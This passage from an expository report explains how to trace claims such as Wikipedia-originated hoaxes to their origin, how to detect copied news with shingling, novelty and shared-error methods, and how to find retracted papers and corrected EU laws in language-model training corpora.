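2. an outside source that later used the claim;
3. a later version of the Wikipedia article that cites this source.

Wikipedia normally keeps the old versions of its articles, each with a date and time, so the first and third records are easier to find than most evidence of copying. For Thornhill, a researcher would search the history of the article on cardboard boxes for the earliest version with his name, then date the books and look for a version of the article that cites one of them. Searching for Thornhill in anything printed before Wikipedia began in 2001 would be just as important. A single packaging manual from 1985 with his name in it would show that the story did not start on Wikipedia.

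The 2018 comment gives none of these dates. On that evidence, Thornhill is a suspect, and the number of books that mention him neither strengthens nor weakens that suspicion.

The same discussion page has a case with all three records. In January 2014 someone edited the article on the British comedian Dave Gorman to say that he had taken a break from stand-up for a sponsored hitchhike around the Pacific Rim. The *Northern Echo*, a newspaper in Darlington, repeated the claim in September. Gorman said on Twitter that the trip had never happened, and an editor deleted the claim. A few days later someone restored it, citing the *Northern Echo* in a footnote.

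If the third record is missing, Wikipedia may still have misled an outside writer, but the loop is incomplete. One editor suspected in 2020 that this was true of most entries on the list. A mountain on the dwarf planet Ceres was named Ysolo Mons after an Albanian aubergine festival that seems to exist only in a hoax added to Wikipedia in 2012. The United States Geological Survey changed the name in December 2016 "to correct an error". The change is good evidence that the hoax did damage, even without a footnote leading back to Wikipedia.

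Dates alone don't prove copying, since Wikipedia and the outside source could both have used an older text. Copying is more likely when the two share a peculiar detail. Two people could easily arrive at the year 1817 separately, but they are unlikely to both come up with a nonsense phrase such as "vegetative electron microscopy".

### Where the trail breaks

Web pages disappear, and their owners change them without saying so. An archived copy shows that a claim was on the page by a certain day, but the claim may have been there for years before. Many pages have no date. A Wikipedia editor who checked a story about the actor Roger Moore found several pages that repeated it. None of the dated pages was older than the April 2007 edit suspected of introducing the story, but the undated ones might have been.

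A search for exact words misses copying between languages. In January 2006 an anonymous user of the French Wikipedia titled an article "cristallogène", using the word for the group of elements that includes carbon and silicon. An editor added "crystallogen" to the English Wiktionary in 2012, another editor copied it into Wikipedia, and chemists began to use it in papers. The second editor later looked for an older source and found only a patent from 2009–2010, whose owner had a French name. By then chemists were using the word with that meaning, so he thought it was too late to call it wrong.

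Other claims can be traced only as far as someone's memory. Hamblin thought he had read about spinach in *Reader's Digest*. Mielewczik and Moll suggest he was thinking of *Science Digest*, which had covered the story in 1979, but nobody can now confirm it.

A bad citation can also lead a researcher to reject a true claim. Many authors have quoted William H. Stewart, a former US surgeon general, as saying that medicine had conquered infectious disease. *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* traces the quotation to people who recalled a speech more than two decades afterwards, without a transcript, and to a later publication with an incorrect citation. It concludes that he never promoted the idea. But other sources document that many doctors, including a Nobel laureate, did believe it between 1948 and the mid-1980s. A correction should therefore remove Stewart's name and cite one of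 those sources.

### What language models can do

Software can already do part of step 4 on a large scale. Chen and colleagues, for example, scored citing sentences against the cited papers. Such scores help a person decide which citations to read first, but they are less useful for judging whether a citation is accurate, because a sentence that leaves out two words such as "in hospital" might still score quite well.

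A language model that can search and open documents can attempt the other steps too. The opioid letter would suit it well, because the letter is five sentences long and the model would answer a yes-or-no question about each article: does it mention that the patients were in hospital? Leung's two reviewers answered that question for 608 articles. A model could make a first pass, and people could then check a random sample of its answers and every case it marked as doubtful. For Thornhill, an ordinary program can find the first version of an article that contains a name, and the model would mainly help with versions that word the claim differently.

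The spinach claim would be much harder to trace. The early tables are in German, and some give iron oxide as a share of the plant's ash, so a reader has to convert the figures before comparing them. People still disagree about how far off the old figure was. Bunge put it at 16 times too high, and Hamblin at no less than 50. A model's training data also probably includes many copies of the decimal-point story, along with the claim that Hamblin invented it, so what the model generates about spinach from memory isn't evidence.

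One wrong link is enough to send the rest of the search to the wrong source. The model should therefore return the passage itself for every step, in the original language, with the date and page, so that a person can open the document. Chen and colleagues tested single links between papers, and good results on those don't show how often a model would get a whole trail right. The model should also list the archives and languages it searched. If it reports that nobody told the decimal-point story before 1981, it may have searched only the places where Sutton looked.

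## Telling independent sources from copies

Tracing a claim by hand shows which sources depend on which, but nobody can do it for every claim in a collection of millions of documents. Software has to identify the copies from the documents themselves, and it makes mistakes. How much those mistakes matter depends on how much evidence a copy adds.

### How much a copy adds

Suppose a surprising claim has a 1% chance of being true before anyone reports it, and a report is ten times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds that it is true start at 1 to 99. One report raises them to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. Three independent reports raise them to 1,000 to 99, or about 91%. But if the second and third reports are reprints of the first, the probability stays at 9%, and a reader who counts them as independent will wrongly put it at 91%.

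Most newspapers use some judgement about what they reprint. Suppose each of the two always reprints a true claim but catches and omits a false one 20% of the time. A reprint is then 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely to appear if the claim is true, so the odds become 10 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 15.6 to 99, or about 14%. It would take more than ten such reprints to add as much evidence as one more independent report. Reprints add even less if the newspapers don't check separately. For example, if they all phone the same misinformed press officer, the calls after the first add no evidence.

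Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the general condition. If source X has already made a claim, agreement from source Y adds evidence only if

P(Y agrees | X agrees, claim true) > P(Y agrees | X agrees, claim false)

Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. But a copier can be more selective than that and still add no evidence. A newspaper that reprints 40% of an agency's stories, choosing the ones that fit the space on the page, is as likely to pick a false story as a true one. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, though Coady agrees that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea. The inequality itself follows from Bayes' rule, but in practice it is hard to know whether a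 particular copier satisfies it.

Separate checking also helps less if everyone checks the same thing. Lahno shows in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth* that a majority of equally competent experts who judge independently can still be a poor guide if they all rely on the same evidence. For example, ten historians who each examine the same forged letter may well all be wrong.

### Finding copies by their wording

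The standard software for finding copies compares wording. It cuts each document into shingles, which are overlapping runs of, say, five words. "The council approved the new bridge on Monday" has four shingles, and changing "Monday" to "Tuesday" alters only the last one. The two versions share three of their five distinct shingles, so their Jaccard similarity (shared shingles divided by all distinct shingles) is 0.6. Changing "new" to "second" instead would alter all four shingles and reduce the similarity to zero. In a full-length article, one changed word affects at most five shingles out of several hundred, so light editing lowers the similarity only slightly, but rewording every sentence lowers it a lot.

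Comparing every pair of documents in a large collection takes too long. In slides for a Stanford data mining course, Leskovec (2025) calculates that, at a million comparisons per second, a million documents would take five days and ten million more than a year. Two shortcuts make the job manageable.

MinHash replaces each document's shingles with a short list of numbers. A hash function gives every shingle an effectively random number, and MinHash keeps only the smallest one from each document. Every shingle in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two minimums match only if that shingle is in both. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity. With 64 different hash functions, the share of matching minimums estimates the similarity to within about 0.06.

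The other shortcut, locality-sensitive hashing, avoids most of the comparisons. The program divides each list into bands and compares only documents that share at least one identical band. Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, used 15 bands of two numbers each to search 10 million newspaper articles. A pair with similarity s has a 1 − (1 − s²)¹⁵ chance of matching in at least one band. The chance is 99.9% for a similarity of 0.6, 14% for 0.1, and practically zero for articles with nothing in common.

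The program then keeps the pairs above a chosen similarity threshold and joins them into chains. If article A resembles B and B resembles C, all three belong to one chain, even if A and C aren't very similar. A chain groups similar texts but doesn't show who copied from whom.

### How much news is copied

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) applied this method to a random sample of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017–2019, published by 6,877 outlets. It compared the first 2,000 characters of each article, using five-word shingles and a threshold of 0.6. The program linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet and grouped them into 12,243 chains. Most chains covered two outlets, but 165 covered between 11 and 50.

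The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection and the matches for many copied articles fell outside it. French online news seems to involve even more copying. In *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2019) found that only 33% of the content was original, and that a quarter of news stories appeared on another site in under four minutes. The 33% isn't directly comparable with the first share, because it measures how much of the content is new, while the first share counts articles with a near-copy.

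To find out why articles matched, Metales and colleagues classified 150 of the linked pairs:

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both outlets ran the same news-agency story | 52 |
| Outlets with the same owner shared an article | 40 |
| Both outlets licensed the same non-agency content, such as a column | 22 |
| Both outlets reproduced the same press release or statement | 8 |
| One outlet republished another's article | 1 |
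| Detector error | 27 |

Shared ownership and licensed content together account for more pairs than agency stories, the best-known kind of copying. An agency credit at the top of an article would not reveal shared ownership or licensing.

All 27 errors came from boilerplate such as login pages, paywall notices and report templates. Deleting every line that occurred in at least 20 articles left 119 linked pairs, of which 116 were real copies. The overall share of linked articles stayed at 18.9%. An AI assistant drafted the classifications, and two authors then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts. They agreed on all 100 pairs about whether one article depended on the other or on a common source, but agreed on the exact label for only 84.

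The method works well on ordinary reprints. Metales and colleagues edited 200 articles as a newspaper might edit agency copy, removing the credit and the first line and cutting the last 30%. The program linked 92% of these to their originals. The researchers then had three language models (phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each reword the same 200 articles, with instructions to keep every fact, name and number. The program linked none of the 600 rewrites, whose typical similarity to the originals was around 0.05, far below any usable threshold.

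Damaged text also makes copies harder to detect. Silcock and colleagues had people find every reprint among the front-page articles of American newspapers on four days between 1930 and 1974. Because of cuts and scanning errors, 19% of the matching pairs did not share any run of ten words. They then scored different programs on how closely their groupings of reprints matched the human ones, with 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Hashing scored 73.7. A neural network trained to give reprints similar numerical representations scored 91.5, and it processed 10 million articles in under 12 hours on a single graphics card. So there is no great practical obstacle to using a better method than hashing on scanned text.

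But a program that measures similarity of meaning can mistake independent reports for copies. Two reporters who cover the same fire separately will describe the same building, street and number of casualties. Many of the neural network's false matches were different articles about the same story, or updated versions with new information. Anyone counting sources who merges two independent reports loses a real confirmation.

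### Looking for new names and numbers

Metales and colleagues therefore tried a test based on what a second report adds. A reporter who goes to the fire will usually come back with another witness or another figure, while a language model that rewrites an existing article mostly keeps the names and numbers it was given. If E(o) is the set of names, dates, amounts and quotations in an earlier report o, and E(r) is the same set for a later report r, the novelty of r is

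N(r | o) = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|

or the share of items in the later report that do not occur in the earlier one. The test treats the later report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. A report with ten items, eight of them already in the earlier article, has a novelty of 0.2 and counts as a copy. If seven of the ten were new, the novelty would be 0.7 and the report would count as a separate source.

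The test caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4, 90% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 81% of those by Llama 3.2. To measure false alarms, two of the authors labelled pairs of articles about the same event and agreed that 100 pairs were independent. The test wrongly flagged one of them. It did worse when phi4 had instructions to add a few invented names, numbers and quotations, and much worse on articles that journalists had written from the same agency story, press release or interview. Metales and colleagues had 63 pairs of this last kind, and the test caught 11, or 17%. A higher threshold catches more of them, but at a price:

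| Novelty below which a report counts as a copy | Plain rewrites by phi4 caught | Rewrites with invented details caught | Journalists' same-source articles caught | Independent reports wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 15% | 6% | 0 of 100 |
| 0.3 | 76% | 47% | 11% | 0 of 100 |
| 0.4 | 91% | 74% | 17% | 1 of 100 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 86% | 30% | 5 of 100 |

The figure for journalists is low because they usually add names and numbers of their own to an agency story, perhaps from a local official, so by this measure the result looks much like independent reporting. The article is partly independent, since the official's comment is new evidence about whatever the official saw. But if the disputed number still comes from the agency, the article adds no evidence about that number. Independence has to be judged claim by claim, which a test that gives one score to a whole article can't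 do. Such a test also can't tell a denial from a confirmation, because "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" contain the same names.

Plain word overlap was better at recognising the journalists' articles, because some of them keep long passages from the source. Given one same-source pair and one independent pair, overlap of five-word shingles ranked the same-source pair as more similar about 90% of the time, compared with a little over 60% for names and numbers. But all these pairs scored below 0.2 for similarity, so a detector with the usual threshold of 0.6 would have missed them all.

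Metales and colleagues suggest adding other evidence that journalists use, such as agency credits, outlet ownership records, publication times and shared errors, but they did not test a detector that uses it. They did test shared quotations, which added nothing beyond names and numbers.

### Why counting chains is unreliable

With a detector that finds 92% of edited reprints, it is tempting to adopt a simple rule and accept a claim once two separate chains have reported it. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which each lie had one original report and ten copies. If the detector misses a copy, that copy looks like a new source, and one miss is enough to satisfy the rule. The chance of at least one miss among ten copies is

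1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

and the rule did accept 57% of the copied lies. Someone spreading a lie can improve on this by sending more copies. With 30, the chance of a miss is 92%. To keep it under 5% with only ten copies, the detector would have to find 99.5% of them.

The rule also rejects every true claim that has only one source. The simulation set the share of such claims at half of all true claims, but plenty of real news also starts with a single reporter.

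The calculation assumes that copies escape detection independently, which may be too pessimistic. Metales and colleagues had phi4 rewrite 20 articles ten times each and ran the novelty test on the rewrites. It missed 6% of them. If the misses had been independent, about 46% of the articles would have had at least one undetected rewrite, but only 15% did, because the misses were concentrated on a few articles. With invented details, 50% of the articles had at least one undetected rewrite, compared with an expected 90%. These results come from only 20 articles and one rewriting model, and a 50% failure rate is still high for a rule meant to keep lies out.

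Neither detector helps when two outlets agree to publish the same lie and each writes its own story, because there is no copy to find. In a later run that used real news articles with inserted claims, the two-chain rule accepted 99% of such lies. The number of chains is better treated as one piece of evidence for a person or a model to weigh, although some models are easily swayed by reprints, as Metales and colleagues also found.

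### Inferring copying from shared errors

An older approach looks for shared mistakes, which can reveal copying even when two sources have no sentence in common. Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints this way to study copied references. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava developed the idea into a statistical method for databases that answer the same questions, such as online bookstores that list author names for the same books.

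A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a shared error is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct answer. Let ε be the chance that a source gets an answer wrong when it works independently, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the share of a copier's answers that it copies. The probability that two sources give the same wrong answer is

- ε²/n if they are independent;
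- εc + (1 − c)ε²/n if one copies from the other.

For the bookstores, Dong and colleagues set ε to 0.2, n to 100 and c to 0.8. The two probabilities are then 0.04% and 16%, so one shared error makes the odds of copying about 400 times higher. A shared correct answer multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and a disagreement divides them by 5. Suppose two stores both list the correct authors for three books, give the same wrong author for a fourth, and disagree about two more. An initial 20% probability of copying then rises to 87%, almost entirely because of the shared error.

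Using this requires knowing which answers are wrong, which is what the program is meant to determine. Dong and colleagues solve the problem by repetition. The program estimates who copies from whom, counts votes with less weight for suspected copiers, uses the winning answers to improve its estimates of copying, and repeats the process until the results stop changing. A source with a 40% chance of depending on one already counted gets 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68 of a vote. Because a source that may be a copy adds a fraction of a vote instead of a whole new source, this method avoids the all-or-nothing decision that makes chain counting fragile.

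In one example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. One source is right about all five. Another is wrong about several, and two more copy from it, so a simple majority vote gets three researchers wrong. At first, a program that looks for copying flags the two best sources as well, with a probability of 87%, because they agree on three answers. After the first vote those three answers look correct, and the probability drops to 18%. The three bad sources still share errors, so the program still flags them. It ends up with four correct employers, and with all five once it also gives more weight to sources that have been right about other researchers.

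Dong and colleagues used real data from 877 bookstores and checked the results for 100 books against the names on the covers. A simple majority vote gave the correct author list for 71% of the books. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and also allowing for each store's accuracy and for similar spellings raised it to 89%. A vote among only the ten stores that others seemed to copy most got 58% right. These were mostly large stores, the kind a buyer might regard as authoritative.

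The bookstore study had no record of which stores had copied. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) had better evidence for flight-information websites, because some displayed a partner's logo or passed searches on to another site. Among 38 websites they found five groups with signs of copying. The most common answer was right 86.4% of the time when every site had a vote, and 92.7% when each group had only one. One group of four sites was right only about half the time, and its repeated errors had been outvoting better sources. Li and colleagues also warn that using wrong information about copying can give worse results than ignoring copying altogether.

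The method has limits for news and scholarship. It needs sources that answer many of the same questions, but a typical false claim is a single sentence in articles that otherwise have little in common. It also needs questions with many possible wrong answers. With only two, a shared error raises the odds of copying by a factor of about 8 instead of 400. And some errors are common enough that people make them independently, such as giving a researcher's previous employer as the current one. Dong and colleagues describe an extension that gives less weight to popular errors, but it requires an estimate of which errors are popular.

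Two websites that each take a law from the official journal will share the journal's errors even if neither copied the other. The program will still link them, which is correct for counting sources because both depend on the same text.

Deliberate falsifiers can defeat copy detection more easily. In one simulation, Dong and colleagues added a group of falsifiers to 25 ordinary sources, five of which were independent. When the falsifiers copied all their answers from one inaccurate member, even 1,000 of them could not get a single false answer accepted. When they copied half and filled in the rest at random, six could do it. Four were enough when they copied from a member that was right about everything except the lie and filled in a fifth of their answers at random. Getting five false answers accepted with this last method took more than 700 falsifiers, because five shared errors are much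 less likely to be a coincidence than one.

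## Finding retracted and corrected documents in a corpus

Copy detection has to work without knowing which claims are false, but with retracted papers and corrected laws, the publisher has already announced the error. A corpus builder only needs to identify which of the affected documents are in the corpus, mostly by checking public lists. This is worth doing because people keep using withdrawn work for years, and what they write from it may also end up in a corpus.

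### How long withdrawn work stays in use

Retraction cuts citations but doesn't end them. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journals and years. Two years after retraction, the retracted papers still received roughly two citations each, about half as many as the others.

Few of these later citations mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, searched open-access biomedical articles for sentences that cite a retracted paper. They excluded citations from the year of the retraction, because those authors might have submitted their articles before the notice came out. Of the 13,252 later citations, only 722 (5.4%) came from articles that acknowledged the retraction. They found these by searching for words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn"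 near the citation and reading the results, so they may have missed a few with other wording. Authors also cited the papers in much the same parts of their articles as before the retraction, which suggests they were using them for the same purposes.

Citations acknowledge famous retractions more often. The *Lancet* fully retracted Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism in 2010, and one study found that 72% of the citations to it from 2011 to 2018 acknowledged the retraction. Someone who knows only this case would probably greatly overestimate how well retractions work.

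In medicine, retracted results can spread through systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a question and often pool their results into one estimate in a meta-analysis. Guidelines for doctors draw on these reviews. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) started from 1,330 retracted clinical trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled results from at least one of them. Of these reviews, 38% came out after the retraction.

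Xu and colleagues then recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials. The pooled effect changed direction in 8.4% of them, and 16.0% gained or lost statistical significance. A meta-analysis can lose significance because it has less data, so not all of these changes mean that the retracted trial was misleading. One 2006 review had pooled eight trials on whether droperidol, an anti-nausea drug, causes dizziness. Journals have since retracted all eight. The Society for Ambulatory Anaesthesia used evidence from that review in a 2014 guideline that describes the safety of anti-nausea drugs as well established, which may be true but can't be shown by those eight trials.

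Wikipedia's editors eventually fix most unflagged citations of retracted papers. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found 1,181 cases in which an English Wikipedia article cited a retracted paper. In 336 of these, the article mentioned the retraction from the start. Of the other 845 citations, editors had added 608 before the retraction and 237 afterwards without a warning. By October 2024 they had fixed about two-thirds of the 845, usually by deleting the citation. The median time to a fix was 3.7 years, counted from when the paper was both retracted and cited in the article.

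Shi and colleagues counted a citation as fixed only if editors removed it or added a warning to the main text. They didn't count notices that a program called RetractionBot puts in the reference list. This strict definition suits a training corpus quite well, since a builder who strips out the references will also strip out the bot's notices. Citations took longer to fix when the cited paper had more academic citations, perhaps because editors are reluctant to challenge a source that looks authoritative.

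These studies mostly cover medicine or well-known papers. Gracia drew 400 papers at random from all fields, each retracted at least two years earlier, and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work. Of these, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. One paper received 637 of the 2,210 late citations, while the median paper received one. A corpus builder with little time could therefore do a lot of good by starting with the most-cited retracted papers.

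### Getting a reliable list

The usual starting point is the Retraction Watch database. According to Crossref's guide to the data, *Retraction Watch*, anyone can download the database as a single table or query it online, and its staff update it every working day. Each row describes one notice and gives the paper's title, journal and dates, the reasons for the notice, and identifiers for both paper and notice. The most useful identifier is the DOI, a permanent code that publishers assign to an article. Papers in the medical index PubMed also have a PubMed number.

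One column shows whether the notice is a retraction, a correction, an expression of concern (a warning, often issued during an investigation) or a reinstatement. A program that does not check this column will treat papers with small corrections as withdrawn.

In the winter of 2023–24, OpenAlex mistakenly reduced all types of notice to one yes-or-no field, so any notice marked a paper as retracted. Hauschke and Nazarovets (2024) report in *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* that the "retracted" papers included a famous 2020 paper that introduced a test for the new coronavirus, although its journal had only corrected it. OpenAlex fixed about 2,300 wrong records after they reported the problem, but some university repositories had already copied the false labels. Two downloadable snapshots from early 2024 also contain them, so anyone still using those files should replace them.

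Using several indexes together finds more retractions, but the indexes often disagree. Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023) combined four indexes and found 49,924 publications that at least one marked as retracted. For 21% of these, another index covered the publication but did not mark it as retracted. Scopus, a commercial database, did not mark 32% of those it covered, compared with 4% for its competitor Web of Science. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing*, a later comparison of 11 databases, also reports low agreement.

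Some of the disagreement comes from labels on the wrong document. When Schneider and colleagues examined 201 of the items by hand, 115 were retracted papers, but 59 were retraction notices. A builder who deletes everything marked "retracted" would delete many of the notices too. For some papers, the notice may be the only record of the retraction in the corpus.

### Matching the list to a corpus

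Most of the matching is easy if the corpus keeps identifiers. Mohasel Arjomandi took 62,735 retracted papers from a copy of Retraction Watch dated 30 October 2026, searched for them by DOI and PubMed number in an open citation database of 107 million works, and found 83.3%. The rest may be missing from the database or listed without a usable identifier. Matches by DOI are very reliable. In a random sample of 300, the database had titles for 292, and all of them agreed with the titles in Retraction Watch.

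Retraction Watch records a missing DOI as a blank or as the word "unavailable", and a missing PubMed number as a blank or a zero. A program should discard these entries before matching papers, or it will match every paper whose PubMed number is recorded as 0 with every other one.

Matching is less certain in the many corpora that keep only a title and a year. Titles such as "Introduction" belong to thousands of documents. Journals also often add a word such as "RETRACTED" to the front of a title, and the program has to remove it before comparing titles.

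Gracia used titles and years to search peS2o, a public corpus of scientific papers for training language models. The search covered 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, all with a unique title of at least 30 characters. It produced 12,651 matches. A check of 150 of them confirmed 145, so the estimated number of retracted papers in the corpus is

12,651 × 145/150 ≈ 12,229

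with a 95% interval of about 11,700 to 12,500. That is nearly a third of the papers in the search. In health and biology the share was 48%. Some of the five errors may be harmless, since Gracia notes that about 3% of matches lead to another publication of the same work.

The corpus contained no mention of the retraction for 115 of the 145 confirmed papers (79%). At that rate, roughly 9,700 retracted papers in the whole corpus are indistinguishable from valid ones. The missing information is fairly easy to get, since OpenAlex correctly marked 392 of 397 papers as retracted in Gracia's separate citation sample.

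The check of 150 matches measures precision, the share of matches that are right. It does not measure recall, the share of retracted papers in the corpus that the search finds. To estimate recall, one would have to identify retracted papers in the corpus another way, perhaps by searching for a distinctive sentence from each, and count how many the title search also finds. Without such a test, the 12,229 is best read as a minimum.

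### Sorting by reason

Not every retraction means the findings are wrong. The shares in this table come from the notices for Gracia's 12,651 matches. A notice can give several reasons, so some papers count more than once. The last column is a rule of thumb.

| Reason in the notice | Share of matches | Are the findings in doubt? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors or unreliable results | 27% | Yes |
| Paper mill (a business that sells fake papers) or manipulated peer review | 22% | Yes |
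| Duplicated or manipulated images | 17% | Usually |
| Plagiarism | 11% | Not necessarily |
| Duplicate publication | 10% | Not necessarily |
| Falsified or fabricated data | 7% | Yes |

A plagiarised article can be accurate, because the original work may be sound. A duplicate publication can be accurate too, but it belongs in a copy chain with the original.

Shi and colleagues searched the listed reasons for retraction for words such as "falsification", "manipulation", "error" and "unreliable", and treated the matching papers as the ones whose findings were in doubt. This is quick, but "error" can also refer to a publisher's mistake, such as printing an article twice.

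Language models can read the notices instead. In *Retractions Revisited* (2026), two models sorted 16,663 notices into fraud, not fraud and unclear. Their labels differed on only 297, which a third model settled, and this identified 1,540 papers retracted for fraud. Those categories suit a study of fraud but not the cleaning of a corpus, because they group honest mistakes with plagiarism and authorship disputes. A result from mixed-up laboratory samples is as unreliable as an invented one. A builder should ask the model whether the notice casts doubt on the findings, and have a person check a sample of the answers.

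### Corrected laws and technical standards

A retraction applies to a whole paper, but a corrigendum may change only a few words in a long law, so a program that checks for corrigenda has to search for passages. Gracia's program took each EU correction, found the act it applied to, and checked whether the act contained the wrong wording or the corrected wording.

The search covered EurlexResources, a public dataset of EU law for training language models. The program could distinguish the erroneous wording from the corrected one for 2,082 corrections in French, Italian or English. The dataset had the erroneous wording in 1,989 of these cases (95.5%). Gracia found no corrigenda among the 337,204 documents checked.

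Many corrections are trivial. In a random sample of 100, Gracia classed 46 as serious because they changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Scope is the most debatable of these criteria, and without it only 20 corrections count as serious. In one serious case, the Italian text of a 2014 directive set a threshold at an average of exactly 500 employees instead of more than 500.

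These errors have also spread to ordinary web pages. Gracia found at least 124 of 1,764 corrected errors (7%) in the French and Italian parts of FineWeb-2, a large collection of web text, though a further check lowered the count to about 116. More than 90% of the confirmed copies were outside the EU's own websites, so deleting those sites from a corpus would leave most of the copies in place.

Gracia searched a sample of FineWeb, a related English collection, for 2,321 verified errata in internet standards. The wrong text of 60 (2.6%) was on pages crawled more than a month after someone reported the error. Only two of the 60 also had their corrected text on such pages. One of the errors gives 51 instead of 53 as the number of a setting in the protocol that assigns network addresses.

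The sample was only about 1/150 of English FineWeb, so the full collection probably contains more. But the result also depends heavily on the choice of date. When Gracia required the page to be later than the erratum's last update, rather than its first report, only two errata remained, mostly because the RFC Editor updated many records in a 2019 migration. The stricter date is probably too late for those records.

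### Failed checks and an AI reader

Gracia set a pass mark for each check in advance, and six checks failed. In the first check of the legal search, only 24 of 30 cases were right. Gracia then lengthened the search rule, and all 30 cases in a new sample passed, but the 95.5% figure depends on a rule that Gracia changed after the first results.

The first check of the peS2o matches also failed, with 25 of 30 correct. This time Gracia followed the rule and drew the larger sample of 150. Combining the two samples gives a precision of 94% and just under 12,000 retracted papers, so the failure makes little difference to the conclusion.

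Two failures came from trying to measure how often web pages repeat errors in EU law. Gracia gave up on estimating a rate and counted confirmed copies instead, so the count of 124 is a minimum. A third came from trying to count citations of retracted papers inside peS2o, which has almost no reference lists, so Gracia used OpenAlex. The fourth concerned how authors use the retracted papers they cite. Gracia could confirm only 24 of 32 citations, partly because publishers' websites blocked the reader. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the paper's results, but the sample is too small to say much about citations in general.

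Anthropic's AI model Claude judged the matches and the seriousness of the legal errors, and the checks were further readings by the same model. Two readings agreed on whether a legal correction was serious in 95.8% of cases, but the model may make the same legal mistake both times. A lawyer was supposed to review these judgements, but Gracia instead used two other AI systems, which had access to Claude's answers. The only human reviewer was a law student, who looked at a handful of examples.

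This matters more for the 46 in 100 figure than for the peS2o count. Judging whether a change in a directive is serious takes legal knowledge, so that figure is much less certain. It is easy to judge whether two titles belong to the same paper, and Gracia published the readings so that others can check them.

Gracia also has a commercial interest. He co-founded Loxyn, which develops the study's measuring tool and has applied for patents. The company may well benefit if uncorrected errors turn out to be common, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the work, although Gracia reports the failures and several failed predictions quite openly.

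### Why asking a model is no substitute

A much simpler method would be to give a language model each paper and ask whether it has been retracted. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested this with three downloadable models running without internet access. Each model received the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles. The test was about as easy as possible, because the articles had attracted a lot of attention online and were retracted well before the models' training data ended.

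The three models recognised 29, 25 and 19 of the articles as retracted, or about 15% on average. Asking all three wouldn't help much, since all three missed 125 of the articles. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, the details it gave were usually wrong.

Thelwall also tested the models on unretracted articles from eight MDPI journals. Given titles and abstracts, the models produced 28 false alarms and 48,803 correct answers, a false alarm rate of 0.06%, excluding replies with no clear answer. Because retracted papers are rare, even a rate this low produces many false alarms relative to the number of retracted papers.

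In a corpus of a million papers where one in a thousand is retracted, the models would flag only about 150 of the 1,000 retracted papers. They would also flag about 600 of the 999,000 valid papers (0.06%), so about one in five of their 750 flags would be right. With Gracia's title matching, about 97 in 100 were right.

One in a thousand is a reasonable guess for the share of biomedical papers that have been retracted, since Mohasel Arjomandi's data include 27,567 retracted papers among 31 million. The 15% is probably too high, because most retracted papers are obscure and a model's training data will contain less about them. Stronger models than the three Thelwall tested may recall more retractions, but no model can recall one that happened after its training, and the database changes every working day.

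Models do much better when the text they are given marks a document as retracted or corrected. Three articles in Thelwall's valid set had "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and with the full text the models recognised this in eight of nine cases. Gracia's larger models likewise nearly always chose the corrected version of a law when a label identified it, though they often gave the wrong version from memory. A chatbot with web access can look up the notice, but a corpus builder can do that directly and far more efficiently.

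A model could also try to judge the paper itself. Thelwall asked the same models whether articles contained clear errors in their methods. One of them, Gemma 3, reported such errors in at least 97% of the articles from every journal, which is too many for its answers to help pick out the papers that deserve retraction.

Special training makes models better at predicting retraction, but not accurate enough to filter a corpus on their own. Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025), in *Pub-Guard-LLM*, trained a model to predict from a paper's abstract, authors and journal whether it is at risk of retraction. On a test set of breast cancer papers, it scored 77 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Similar models without this training scored between 19 and 41. But a quarter of the test papers were retracted. If precision and recall were both about 76%, the model would wrongly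 flag about 8% of the valid papers. In a corpus with one retracted paper per thousand, only about one flag in a hundred would then be right. Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues designed the system to warn editors before peer review, where a false alarm only leads to a second look, but a corpus builder who deleted every flagged paper would lose that 8% of valid papers.

### What matching misses

A match by DOI finds the journal's version of a paper. It may miss a preprint, a translation or a press release with the same findings. It also misses retractions issued after the search. Hsiao and Schneider found that just over half of retractions came within two years of publication, but in 2020 a journal retracted a paper from 1975. A builder should repeat the search with a fresh list before each new training run.

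Many unreliable papers never receive a retraction or correction notice. *Beyond retractions*, a commentary on the study of retracted trials, describes formal retractions as the tip of a much larger iceberg. Nobody knows how many unreliable papers have no notice, and checking a corpus against a list of notices cannot find them.

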